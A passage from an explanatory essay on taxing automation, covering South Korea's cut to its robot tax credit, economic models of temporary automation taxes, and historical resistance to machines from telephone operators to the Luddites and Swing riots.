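A firm that buys a $100,000 robot also gets ordinary tax deductions worth about $19,500 in present value. After those deductions and the credit, a medium-sized firm paid about $75,500 for the robot before the reform and $77,500 after it, an increase of 2.6%. If the cut in the credit caused the whole 28% fall in robot purchases, the percentage fall in purchases was more than ten times the percentage rise in price.

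A small increase in the price of robots can lead a firm to choose a worker instead when the decision is close, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. But this explanation requires more than a quarter of robot purchases to have been that close, and firms that did not claim the tax credit had no reason to respond. Kang, Lee and Quach found in tax records that only about 25% of large firms and 5% of small ones claimed it, though firms that buy robots are presumably more likely to do so.

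Braun points out that other tax changes have also had surprisingly large effects. Eric Zwick and James Mahon found that raising bonus depreciation by 20 percentage points increased investment in eligible equipment by 10% to 17%. Another study found that investment fell by 17% to 20% after a government abolished a 40% bonus. On Braun's assumptions, a 40% bonus is worth about $1,800 on a $100,000 machine, slightly less than the $2,000 that the Korean firm lost. A fall of around 20% would therefore fit earlier research and is well within the margin of error of the Korean estimate.

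The fall in firms' total investment is harder to explain. It was 2.8% of assets, or about $1.5 million a year for a firm with average assets. Robots made in Korea cost about $22,000 on average, so that amount would buy nearly 70 a year. The firms had an average of 175 employees, so most of the lost investment must have been for things other than robots. Some of those also qualified for the credit, but a shortage of cash cannot explain much of the fall, because the reform cost a firm at most two cents for each dollar it invested.

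### What else changed at the same time

The government announced the plan in August 2017, when purchases still earned the old credit. Yoon reported in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* that the existing credit was due to expire at the end of 2017 and that the government proposed to extend it at the lower rates. Firms planning to buy robots in early 2018 therefore had good reason to buy them a few months sooner, which would make the later fall in installations look larger than it was. But such a rush should have raised installations in 2017, and Braun dates the start of Korea's decline to that year. Shifting purchases by a few months also cannot explain why installations stayed low relative to Japan through 2021.

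In 2018, the government also reduced a tax credit for safety equipment by two percentage points. That change gave firms little reason to buy fewer robots, so it does not weaken the comparison with Japan much, but it could easily have reduced total investment in fixed assets, which includes safety equipment. The new government also reduced research credits for large firms. The estimates for individual firms may therefore reflect a package of policies toward large firms and business groups, and firms' expectations of more such policies.

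The most serious problem for the comparison with Japan is a rise in corporate tax. South Korea raised its top rate by three percentage points in 2018, and investment in facilities fell in both 2018 and 2019, according to Lee's *If Corporate Tax Burden Decreases by 1%P, Facility Investment Increases by 6.3%*. In their comparison of individual firms, Braun and her coauthors excluded those large enough to pay the higher rate. They could not do this for robots, because the robot data cover whole industries. South Korean robots are concentrated in electronics and car manufacturing, which include some of the country's largest companies. Part of the 28% could therefore be a response to the higher corporate tax.

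The employment result is harder to interpret because the minimum wage rose by almost 30% over 2018 and 2019, which took it from 53% to 63% of the median wage. *The Economic Effects of a Rapid Increase in the Minimum Wage* (Doh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this reduced manufacturing employment by about 3%, and finds signs that firms replaced low-skilled workers with more skilled workers or machines. More expensive labor makes robots more attractive, so the minimum wage is unlikely to explain why robot installations fell, and may have hidden part of the effect of cutting the credit.

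For employment, the bias could go the other way. If the minimum wage affected independent small firms more than subsidiaries of large groups, because the small firms paid less, they may have cut jobs or bought machines in response. The subsidiaries would then appear to hire more and invest less by comparison, even if the tax credit had no effect. Matching firms by total staff costs reduces but doesn't remove this problem, because two firms can have the same wage bill and very different hourly pay. The estimated job gains of about 4% are close in size to the 3% loss that Doh and colleagues attribute to the minimum wage, so even a moderate difference in exposure to the minimum wage could matter.

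The fall in robot installations is therefore better established than the rise in employment, though the cut in the tax credit may not have caused all of it. Neither result is a reliable basis for predicting the effects of the 10% automation tax that Acemoglu and colleagues modeled, because that tax would also affect robots that save companies much more money.

### What happened to the credit

Robots continued to spread after the reform. About 2.2 times as many firms used them in 2021 as in 2017, according to a Bank of Korea study reported in Asia Economy's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*. South Korean factories had about 1,012 robots for every 10,000 workers in 2023, still the highest density in the world, according to ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026). Braun cautions that the same cut could have different effects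 in a less automated country, because an additional robot may add less where so many are already in place.

The Bank of Korea study also found that employment grew about 2% less at firms that adopted robots than at other firms, which is some further evidence that robots replace workers in South Korea. Firms that adopted AI increased employment instead. But those firms were using AI from before ChatGPT, so the difference is weak evidence about the effects of current systems that can do much of a support team's work.

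From January 2021, the government merged the separate automation credit with the credits for safety, energy saving and other purposes into a single investment credit, according to PwC's *Korea, Republic of*. The study of individual firms runs through 2021, so its last year partly reflects the new system. That may matter because the investment gap between affected and unaffected firms narrowed in 2019 and 2020 and widened again in 2021.

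Some critics of robot taxes now want a larger subsidy. In *Don't tax the robot* (The Korea Times, 2025), Robert Atkinson and Kim Se-jin of ITIF, a US think tank, argue that an aging country with a shrinking workforce needs more automation, and they ask for a 10% investment credit for firms of every size. Braun and her coauthors also see little need for a robot tax at present, but they prefer a tax system that treats all technologies alike, because they think the old credit led companies to buy robots that were not worth their cost.

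## Economic models of a temporary tax on automation

In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax the inputs companies use in production, even if it needs revenue and wants to reduce inequality. Robots and AI services are such inputs, so the theorem supports a tax system that treats all technologies alike. Economists have since found several reasons to make an exception for automation. In some of their models, the best policy is a tax of a few percent, while in one it is to halve the speed of automation. In the models that follow workers over time, the tax ends once today's workers have moved to other jobs or retired.

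### The case against taxing inputs

Diamond and Mirrlees's result supports the usual advice to let a company replace its support workers with cheaper AI and then compensate the people who lose from the switch. The government would subsidize the kind of work the support workers do and raise taxes on the work of people who gain from AI, such as engineers. This can give everyone the same after-tax income as an automation tax would, with money left over.

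For this to work, the government needs a separate tax rate for each kind of work. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) point out in *Should Robots be Taxed?* that real income taxes do not make this distinction. A support agent and an engineer who each earn $60,000 owe the same tax, even if the engineer earned the money in a third of the time. If the government cannot tax them at different rates, it may want to change their wages, which a tax on machines can do.

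A tax on automation changes relative wages only if machines affect some workers differently from others. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that distorting production achieves nothing useful if workers differ only in how productive they are. Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that it can help when people do different kinds of work, and most of the case for taxing robots builds on his result. Acemoglu and colleagues justify their 10.15% automation tax differently, as a way to make up for badly chosen tax rates on labor and capital.

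### Workers who can no longer change occupation

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, robots replace routine workers, such as clerks and machine operators, and make non-routine workers more productive. As robots get cheaper, the pay gap between the two groups widens. The model predicts that under the current US tax system, inequality would rise greatly and routine workers would be substantially worse off.

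The government would like to give routine workers money, but it can see only what people earn, not their occupation or hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clerk earns $20 an hour and an engineer $60. The clerk makes $800 in a 40-hour week, which the engineer could make in a little over 13 hours. If the government gives a generous payment to people who earn $800 a week, some engineers will cut their hours to collect it. This limits how much the government can give the clerks.

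A robot tax narrows the pay gap. If it raises the clerk's wage to $22 and lowers the engineer's to $58, the clerk earns $880 a week, and the engineer now needs more than 15 hours to earn the same. This makes working part-time to collect the payment less attractive to the engineer, so the government can afford to be more generous to clerks. But the tax also leads companies to use fewer robots than would be most productive, and the best tax balances the two effects.

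When Guerreiro and colleagues fitted their model to US data, the best tax was 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. The tax ends because people in the model choose an occupation before they start work and keep it until they retire. Making routine work such as clerical jobs pay better therefore can't draw in existing workers, but it would draw in more young people just as robots take that work over. The government treats future routine workers less generously to encourage people to learn other skills.

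How long the tax should last depends on how easily workers can change occupations. Guerreiro and colleagues cite research by Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar, who found that older generations hardly move between occupations when relative wages change, while new generations respond strongly. No worker is completely unable to switch, though, and this reason for a tax weakens as switching gets easier.

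The plan also requires the government to keep its promise to end the tax. In thirty years, a new group of routine workers will no longer be able to change occupation, and the government will be tempted to help them with another robot tax. If young people expect this, they have less reason to avoid routine work. The model's temporary tax can therefore become permanent in practice, with worse results than the model predicts.

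Bill Gates has proposed a robot tax for a different reason, to replace the taxes that displaced workers used to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues' model does not support that reason, because in it automation raises output and total tax revenue.

A 7% tax would also save few jobs where AI is much cheaper than people. The support team costs its company $5.40 a query, including payroll tax. If the AI costs $5.20 a query, the tax raises its price to $5.56, and the company keeps the team. If the AI costs $2.00, the tax raises its price to only $2.14, and the company still replaces the team.

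### Which wages the tax narrows

*Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel 2018) uses three groups of workers instead of two, which makes it less clear whether robots should be taxed at all. Routine workers earn mid-level wages. Cognitive non-routine workers, such as managers, earn more, and manual non-routine workers, such as cleaners, earn less. A robot tax raises routine wages relative to both, so it narrows the gap between routine workers and the higher-paid group but widens the gap between routine workers and the lower-paid group. In principle, the best policy could even be a robot subsidy.

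Thuemmel fitted the model to US wage data and to estimates of how industrial robots affected local wages between 1990 and 2007. In the fitted model, the best policy is a small tax.

| | Best robot tax | Gain per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Workers cannot change occupation | 1.8% | $21.14 |
| Workers can change occupation | 0.86% | $9.22 |

The tax is less effective when workers can switch occupations, because higher wages for routine work attract some non-routine workers, whose arrival pushes those wages back down. Thuemmel concludes that the results do not provide a strong case for taxing robots.

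Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reached a similar figure with a different method. According to Thuemmel, they derived a formula for the best robot tax that requires only a few measurable quantities, chiefly how strongly wages respond to robots, along with income tax rates and the shares of income that go to different workers and to robots. The formula relies on few assumptions about how the economy works, but it holds only if the rest of the tax system is already optimal.

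Both studies also found that the best tax can fall as robots get cheaper, even as inequality rises. In Thuemmel's model, the best tax eventually approaches zero, and the gain from it never exceeds $25 per person per year. A likely reason for the decline is that robots do more of the economy's work as they get cheaper, so discouraging their use reduces output more. In these models, raising the tax step by step as automation spreads would be the opposite of the best policy.

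The estimates come from industrial robots, which mainly replace people in the middle of the pay scale. AI can also replace well-paid office workers, and then a tax on it may increase inequality. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models this case with two groups, cognitive and manual workers. In the model, ordinary machinery raises cognitive wages relative to manual wages, while AI lowers them. As long as cognitive workers earn more, AI narrows the gap, and the best policy is to subsidize AI and tax ordinary machinery.

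The advice reverses once AI has lowered cognitive wages so far that cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. After that, more AI widens the gap between the two groups in the other direction, so the government should tax AI and subsidize ordinary machinery and manual work. A universal basic income would not change this result, because giving everyone the same amount leaves the gap unchanged.

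Growiec and colleagues think economies could soon reach this point. The payroll data do not suggest that the United States has reached it, since employment among experienced workers in exposed occupations has held up. Their model does not specify how large the tax should be. Its workers also cannot actually switch between the two kinds of work, so the turning point depends on what cognitive workers would gain by moving rather than on how many move.

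### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi recommend a much stronger policy. They find that automation should proceed at half its present speed, according to *Slowing down automation may have economic benefits*, which Olson (2022) wrote for Dartmouth College. The government would tax automation for about 40 years and then stop.

Their reason is that displaced workers may spend long periods unemployed or retraining, and can borrow little against what they will earn later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine brings a company $50,000 and costs a clerk $40,000 in pay over two years, after which she earns as much as before. In dollars, society is $10,000 better off. But the clerk has no savings and cannot get a loan, so for two years she cuts back on food and rent. Avoiding that would be worth far more than $40,000 to her. The company ignores this hardship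 when it decides how fast to automate.

Slower automation leaves fewer people looking for new work at any one time, and more workers retire before a machine replaces them. Beraja and Zorzi calculated the effects with a model that reproduces the decline since the 1970s of routine occupations in the United States, such as welding, machine operation and filing. In their model, halving the speed of automation benefits workers as much as a permanent 4% increase in consumption. That is $1,600 a year for someone who spends $40,000, compared with the $9 to $21 in Thuemmel's model.

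Most of this difference comes from what the models include. In Thuemmel's model, people lose only through lower wages, and nobody spends time out of work. In Beraja and Zorzi's, workers suffer most during the transition, when slower automation helps them.

The size of the gain depends on the government having no better way to get money to people between jobs. Loans, longer unemployment benefits or wage insurance would help the clerk directly and let the company install the machine. Zorzi suggests spending the proceeds of the tax on retraining or on payments like those the United States has made to workers who lost their jobs to trade, though this goes beyond the study. If such payments worked well, there would be less reason for the tax that funds them. But governments have often failed to deliver them, so the case for the tax is stronger in practice than it would be in a country with generous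 insurance.

The tax ends for much the same reason as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. New generations can train for occupations that are less at risk, so the government has no reason to keep slowing automation on their behalf.

### Lost customers

Another argument for an automation tax is that workers are also customers. A company that replaces its workers keeps all the savings on wages, but the people it lays off spend less at other companies too. Because each company ignores its rivals' losses, companies may together automate so much that even their own profits suffer.

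In a simple model, ten identical firms pay a worker 1 for each task, and AI can do the task for 0.3, which saves 0.7. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, so their income falls by 0.7 per task. Workers spend half of their income on the ten firms' products, so each automated task reduces the ten firms' combined sales by 0.35. The cost of converting one more task to AI equals the share of tasks the firm has already automated, so a firm that has automated 35% of its tasks pays 0.35 to convert the next one.

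A firm that decides on its own loses only a tenth of those sales, or 0.035. It keeps automating until converting another task would cost 0.7 − 0.035 = 0.665, so it automates 66.5% of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole 0.35 and stop at 0.7 − 0.35, or 35%. With *s* for the saving per task, *d* for the sales lost per task, *N* for the number of firms and *k* for how quickly conversion gets harder (1 in this example), the general formulas are:

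- share automated when firms decide separately: (*s* − *d*/*N*) / *k*
- share that maximizes their joint profits: (*s* − *d*) / *k*
- tax per task that closes the gap: *d* × (1 − 1/*N*)

In the example, the tax is 0.315 per task, which equals what each automated task costs the other nine firms. The following table shows the results for a firm with 100 tasks.

| | Tasks automated | Change in the firm's profit | Income of its current and former workers |
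|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Firms decide together | 35 | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| Firms decide separately | 66.5 | +1.2 | 53.5 |

Competition eliminates four-fifths of the profit the firms could have made from AI, and workers also lose far more. An informal agreement would not help, because a firm that held back would still lose sales because of layoffs at the other nine, and would give up its own savings. If five of the firms acted as one, those five would still automate 52.5% of their tasks.

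Other policies often fail in the model because they do not change what a firm gains from automating one more task. A tax on profits takes the same percentage whatever the firm decides, so the most profitable decision stays the same. A basic income raises every firm's sales by an amount that does not depend on automation. The tax that does work, 0.315 per task, more than doubles the AI's price of 0.3, while the taxes in the models of Guerreiro and colleagues and of Thuemmel add a few percent to the price of a robot.

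### What happens to the money

How much firms over-automate depends on where the money goes after a layoff. Owners also spend, and displaced workers may find better jobs than the example assumes.

| Change to the example | Firms automate | Best for joint profits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Owners spend half of their profits on the firms' products | 63.6% | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 60% of their pay | 68% | 50% |
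| Displaced workers recover all of their pay | 70% | 70% |
| New jobs pay 20% more than the old ones | 71% | 80% |

Owners' spending makes little difference, because each firm still gets only a fraction of what its owners and workers spend. New jobs matter much more. If displaced workers recover all of their pay, the gap disappears without any tax, and if their new jobs pay better than the old ones, firms automate too little and the government should subsidize automation. Wage insurance and effective retraining therefore reduce the problem by helping workers recover lost pay. In the past, displaced workers have usually recovered much less than their full pay.

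Lower prices weaken the argument further. The ten firms produce just as much with AI as with people, and when customers have less to spend, the price falls until everything sells. The firms' lost revenue is therefore savings for whoever buys the products, including the workers. If AI also produces more per task than a person does, each firm has an extra reason to automate, because it hopes to take customers from its rivals. When every firm automates, none takes customers from the others, but customers still get more goods for their money. The model leaves out this gain because it measures profits and wages in money.

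Measured in goods instead of money, replacing a worker in the example uses up AI worth 0.3, plus the cost of conversion. If the worker's next job produces only 0.3, society gains nothing and loses the cost of conversion. If it produces 0.9, society gains 0.6 before that cost. The real harm occurs when displaced workers do not find productive work, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where the labor market creates too few jobs. The loss of customers is mostly a result of this.

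The model also leaves out the economy beyond the ten firms. Layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others, which makes the problem worse. But the 0.3 that a firm pays for AI becomes wages and profits in the AI industry, and the money that owners save can pay for new investment. These flows make the problem less severe.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by a research institute at the AI company Anthropic, reaches a very different result about total output. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. GDP still grows by 15% a year, while the labor share falls from 60% to 45%. The model derives GDP from AI's effect on productivity, so the danger in this model is that workers receive a smaller share of a much larger total.

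Falling profits during a wave of layoffs would be evidence for the lost-customer argument, because technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. Economists could look for this pattern in industries where many competing firms are replacing workers at the same time, such as customer support. So far, too few workers have been displaced for such a test.

### Models in which other taxes do better

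A government that has better taxes available has less reason to tax robots. In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), Ryota Nakatani and Hiroaki Miyamoto compare four taxes in a model of the US economy in which automation has become 50% more productive. They change one tax at a time and give any extra revenue to unskilled workers, the group that automation displaces. The best robot tax rate in this model is zero, because although low rates help unskilled workers a little, companies accumulate fewer machines in response, and skilled workers and owners of capital lose more than unskilled workers gain.

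The result changes only under strong assumptions. The best tax is 0.2% if automation becomes 150% more productive, and 1% if it becomes 200% more productive. How easily machines can replace people matters more. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, roughly the percentage by which companies increase machines per worker when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines. Nakatani and Miyamoto start from an elasticity of 1.9, which is close to existing estimates. At 20, where a machine is nearly a perfect replacement for an unskilled worker, the best robot tax rises to almost 10%. The elasticity for AI that could do everything a support agent does would be closer to 20 than to 1.9.

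In this model, a tax on consumption helps most. The best rate is 66.8%, which benefits people on average as much as a 9.19% increase in consumption would, although output falls by about a fifth. Nakatani and Miyamoto warn against taking that rate literally. The warning is justified, since they advised cutting the consumption tax in their April draft but raising it by July. The robot tax was zero in both versions.

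This zero tax conflicts less with the case for a temporary tax than it seems to. Nakatani and Miyamoto compare the economy before automation improves with the economy long after it has adjusted, and Guerreiro and colleagues' robot tax is also zero in the long run. The government in Nakatani and Miyamoto's model can also identify unskilled workers, tax their wages separately and send them money. That comes close to the condition in Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem, and Guerreiro and colleagues argue that real governments do not meet that condition.

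Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, propose taxing the workers who gain from AI and paying those it replaces, without limiting its use. In their model, the wages of engineers who can build AI rise faster than GDP, because the AI industry competes with other employers for them. The wages of workers who are neither replaced by AI nor needed to build it, such as nurses, rise in line with GDP. Workers whom AI can replace find other work, but their wages fall as AI gets cheaper.

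The right tax on engineers depends on what the government promises the people AI makes worse off. If it promises only that they can consume as much as before AI, the tax rises at first and later falls, because a small share of the engineers' growing income eventually covers the cost. If it promises that everyone will gain equally, the tax has to keep rising as AI improves and the wage gap widens.

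Jackson and Kanik assume that engineers work the same hours however heavily the government taxes them, so redistribution doesn't reduce output. This assumption rules out the problem that led Guerreiro and colleagues to a robot tax, which is that highly paid workers could cut their hours to collect payments meant for others. In practice, a tax on engineers would also fall on other people with high incomes, and it would miss anyone who gains from AI on an ordinary salary.

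The paper also considers a single company that controls AI and charges a high price for it. The high price slows substitution without any tax, and the wages of replaceable workers fall less, but there is less output to share. If AI companies competed, workers in the AI industry would be better off after tax, and the government could still protect the people AI replaces.

All of these models let companies automate as fast as they like unless a tax stops them. Gans and Landry (2026) argue in *Training Your Replacement* that companies may already be automating more slowly than is efficient, because AI often has to learn a job from the person who does it. That person can obstruct the training by leaving out context or handling customers where no software records the conversation. Workers also have less reason to fear dismissal when successful training will end their jobs anyway, so the company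 has to pay more to keep them motivated. The extra cost can lead the company to train AI more slowly and adopt it less often.

Meta ran into this kind of resistance in April 2026, when it began recording employees' keystrokes and screens to train AI. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the program, and by June the company had scaled it back. Gans and Landry's remedy is a bonus for completing the training, which a company can pay without government help. Their argument applies where a company still needs its own staff to train the AI, and much less where it can buy a system already trained to do the work.

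### What happened to telephone operators

The case for a temporary tax depends on current workers bearing most of the loss from automation while later generations adapt. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross tested this with telephone operators, who connected calls by hand. This work was one of the most common jobs for American women in the early twentieth century, until AT&T introduced mechanical switches. The company converted its network city by city, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had switched with cities that had not yet switched.

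EIG's *AI*, an essay from a US think tank, summarizes research on telephone operators replaced by automatic switches. Women who were operators when the switches arrived often lost their jobs. Years later they were less likely to be working, and those who had found new jobs tended to be in lower-paid occupations. Young women who reached working age afterwards suffered no lasting harm. Companies in other industries hired them, and wages did not fall much.

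People who had already chosen the occupation lost out, while those who could still choose did about as well as before, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume. This shows who needed help, but not whether slower conversion would have been the best way to help them. EIG, by contrast, is glad that the government did not stop automatic switching, which led to today's digital networks. It thinks policy should support existing workers and help them move to other industries.

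A slower conversion would have helped existing operators only if AT&T had stopped hiring new ones. Otherwise more young women would have learned the job and lost it later, when they too were less able to move. Similarly, a tax that keeps a support department open for another ten years protects the current team but can also draw in 22-year-olds who will be in their thirties when the tax ends.

So far, the payroll data show young workers in AI-exposed occupations losing ground, but not experienced workers like the telephone operators. The two cases may be more alike than they look, because the number of young operators also fell sharply after the switches arrived. Those young women took other jobs, as young people may be doing now.

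The models are therefore awkward to apply to AI at present. They imply taxing automation to protect established workers, who have mostly kept their jobs, and encouraging young people to choose other occupations, which many may already be doing. Steering young people elsewhere works if they can tell which occupations are safe. Young women in the 1930s could see that switchboard jobs were disappearing while office jobs were not. A student choosing a degree in 2026 has to guess what AI will be able to do by 2030, and if it spreads through most office work at once, there may be no obvious occupation to choose instead.

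A company that hires fewer juniors also trains fewer of the experienced workers that it and its competitors will need in ten years. It has little reason to take this into account, because a trained worker can leave for a rival. This would be a reason to slow the replacement of beginners in particular, but a tax that ends when today's established workers retire does not address the loss of training.

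## English resistance to textile and threshing machines

English governments restricted some labor-saving machines in the sixteenth century, but by the early nineteenth they were using soldiers to protect such machines. This history offers evidence on whether resistance delays machines, whether a delay helps the workers of the time, and what people born later lose by it. Only the laws and official decisions are direct evidence about a policy of slowing the replacement of workers, because although riots also make machines more expensive to use, nobody can control by how much or for how long.

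### A banned machine and a refused patent

A gig-mill raises the fibers on woollen cloth with a roller covered in prickly plant heads, a job workers used to do by hand. British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 1* lists an "Act for the putting down of Gigg-Mills" among the laws passed in the session that ended in April 1552. According to the act's preamble, the mills damaged the cloth.

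The ban was not very effective. London clothworkers were still complaining about gig-mills under Charles I, about eighty years later, and by 1802 similar machines had been running in Gloucestershire for some time. When a machine of the same name reached Wiltshire in about 1802, workers rioted and demanded that Parliament enforce the old law. According to William Cunningham's history *The Industrial Revolution*, a parliamentary committee in 1806 mainly wanted to know whether the machine harmed the cloth. Once convinced that it worked at least as well as hand labor, the committee's members saw no reason to help the workers. Parliament repealed the old woollen laws in 1809. A ban justified by a machine's poor work is hard to defend once the machine works well, however many people it displaces.

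A more famous case of a ruler protecting workers is much less certain. William Lee invented a frame for knitting stockings in about 1589, and Elizabeth I is supposed to have refused him a patent because the machine would make beggars of her poor subjects who knitted by hand. Conversable Economist's *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019) traces her words to an 1831 book by Gravenor Henson, a trade union leader who wanted the government to regulate the hosiery industry. Henson relied on old stocking makers who had begun their apprenticeships more than a century after the supposed conversation. Lee is also usually described as a clergyman, but Science Museum Group's *William Lee* finds no clear evidence that he was one.

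Even in Henson's version, jobs were only one of the queen's reasons for refusing. She was disappointed that the machine made woollen stockings instead of silk ones, and she thought a monopoly on everyone's stockings was too much to give one person. Courtiers already held monopolies on more than a hundred goods, including iron, salt and oil, and Parliament was starting to object. *William Lee and the Stocking Knitting Frame* also mentions bad harvests and unemployment around the time of a second refusal. A concern about jobs is therefore plausible, but nobody can tell how much it mattered.

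Lee could still use his frame after he was refused a patent, but he had no exclusive right to it and no reward from the government. He eventually took it to France, where he died in 1610. By the 1620s the frame was an established way of making stockings. The refusal may have delayed it by a few decades at most, and Lee spent part of that time adapting it to silk.

### The Luddites

By 1811, the knitters of Nottinghamshire worked with Lee's frame, which had once threatened their trade. The Luddites, who took their name from a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, began smashing frames there that year because they objected to how employers used them. They mostly targeted employers who cut pay, hired people without proper training, or produced cheap stockings sewn together from cut pieces.

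In Yorkshire, the attackers did want to stop machines from replacing workers. Croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked gig-mills and the new shearing frames. Cunningham writes that employers who used shearing frames could do without some of their men, and that the woollen industry had no hope of expanding. Cheaper finishing would therefore not create enough new work to make up for the lost jobs.

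Workers had few legal ways to resist. Laws of 1799 and 1800 banned unions, so workers could not openly negotiate limits on machinery the way dockworkers later did. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties in 1812, and Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. In January 1813, the authorities in York hanged 17 men, three of them for murdering a mill owner. Attacks resumed in the Midlands in 1814 and continued until 1816.

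The violence did not save the croppers' jobs. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) cites a contemporary count in which Yorkshire's gig-mills increased from 5 in 1806 to 72 in 1817, and its machine-driven shears from about 100 to more than 1,400. By 1817, most of the county's croppers had little or no work. The attacks may have slowed the spread of machines, but any delay was too short for the croppers to keep working until retirement.

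Attacks could also lead an owner to move his business elsewhere. After Luddites destroyed the lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough in 1816, he moved to Devon, so Loughborough lost the jobs but the technology stayed in England.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The largest wave of unrest began in the countryside in August 1830. Threshing separates grain from its husks, and farm laborers did it by hand in winter, when there was little other work. It provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered one about ten times. Laborers and village craftsmen destroyed machines, burned farm property and sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". There were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties.

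Historians have also blamed the riots on the bad harvest, an overstretched system of poor relief, and enclosure, which took away common land where laborers had kept animals. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes, small local districts in England and Wales, to find out how much the machines mattered. They located threshing machines through farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, mostly for the sale or rental of farms that had one. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

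This gap could be misleading, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew less often on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines. Before 1830, these parishes had been no calmer than others, and they had similar population density and spending on poor relief. If soil affected the riots only through the machines, the difference in unrest between clay and lighter soils reflects the machines' effect.

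By this method, each additional recorded machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, whereas a simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4. The larger number overstates the effect of each actual machine, because most machines never appeared in a newspaper. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but a machine had been advertised in only 36 of them. If newspapers recorded about one machine in nine, each actual machine caused about 0.7 riots. The estimate would also be too high if wheat districts had some other new reason to riot in 1830, such as the poor harvest. Even so, it is good evidence that the machines contributed to the unrest.

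Machines were linked to far fewer riots where laborers had other ways to make a living. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes nearer to manufacturing towns as in those farther away, and it was also weaker where less land had been enclosed. Caprettini and Voth treat these results as suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups. In an article by the American Economic Association, Voth concludes that governments should let productive technology spread but make sure people do not lose too much from it.

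### Did the riots keep threshing machines away?

The Swing rioters probably achieved a longer delay than the Luddites. In *Captain Swing* (1969), Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the Swing riots the most effective machine-breaking movement of the nineteenth century, because many farmers were slow to bring threshing machines back. An early draft of the parish study, Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), reported that machine adoption and patenting both slowed for decades in areas with riots. The 2020 version does not include this result, so the result is weak evidence for a long delay.

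Farmers may have given up threshing machines easily because they gained little from them. Farm labor was cheap in winter, and parishes had to support laborers who had no work, so a farmer who saved on wages could lose part of the savings to higher local taxes. Machine threshing was close to so-so automation, so a modest threat was enough to make it unattractive. The same threat would have done less to deter a cotton mill owner whose machines cut costs substantially.

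Some local magistrates openly advised farmers to stop using threshing machines. This was the closest thing in 1830 to a deliberate policy of slowing the replacement of workers. In December, the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates not to make such concessions. The courts passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of them and transported hundreds of people to Australia.

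The laborers had little bargaining power left in winter, but their riots may have contributed to the reform of Parliament in 1832. Caprettini and Voth cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that connects the two. The reform gave the vote to more property owners and tenants, but not to farm laborers.

### Would slower machines have helped workers?

Carl Benedikt Frey makes the best-known case that workers had good reason to resist. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), he argues that many of those displaced in the industrial revolution never shared in its gains, and that ordinary wages took decades to rise much. He writes that governments had often restrained machines for fear of unrest, and that Britain stopped as manufacturers gained influence and foreign competition made falling behind more dangerous. Frey does not wish Britain had blocked the machines, since later generations became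 far richer. He wants governments to help the people who lose out, partly so that they do not turn against technology.

Much of the argument relies on wage data. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The table shows his annual growth rates.

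| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

The labor share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, and returned to its old level by 1900. Allen explains this with a model in which new technology requires large investments in factories, equipment and cities. Capital was scarce at first, so its return rose from about 10% a year to more than 20%. Owners invested part of their profits. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to grow with productivity.

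The 34-point gap between output and wages does not measure what workers would have gained from slower machines. When Allen ran the model with productivity growing only at its pre-industrial rate, inequality did not rise and workers kept a larger share of output, but income per person did not grow. When he kept the machines and removed the rapid population growth, the lag in wages almost disappeared. Population growth had made the shortage of capital much worse because each new worker needed equipment and housing.

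Slowing the spread of the machines could still have helped particular groups. Allen's figures are averages, and an average can hold steady while croppers or hand weavers lose their livelihoods, as later happened to many telephone operators. A cropper aged 45 in 1806 would have gained a good deal from keeping his trade for another fifteen years, but a boy who became an apprentice during those years would have learned a skill that was about to lose its value.

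### Disputes over the wage data

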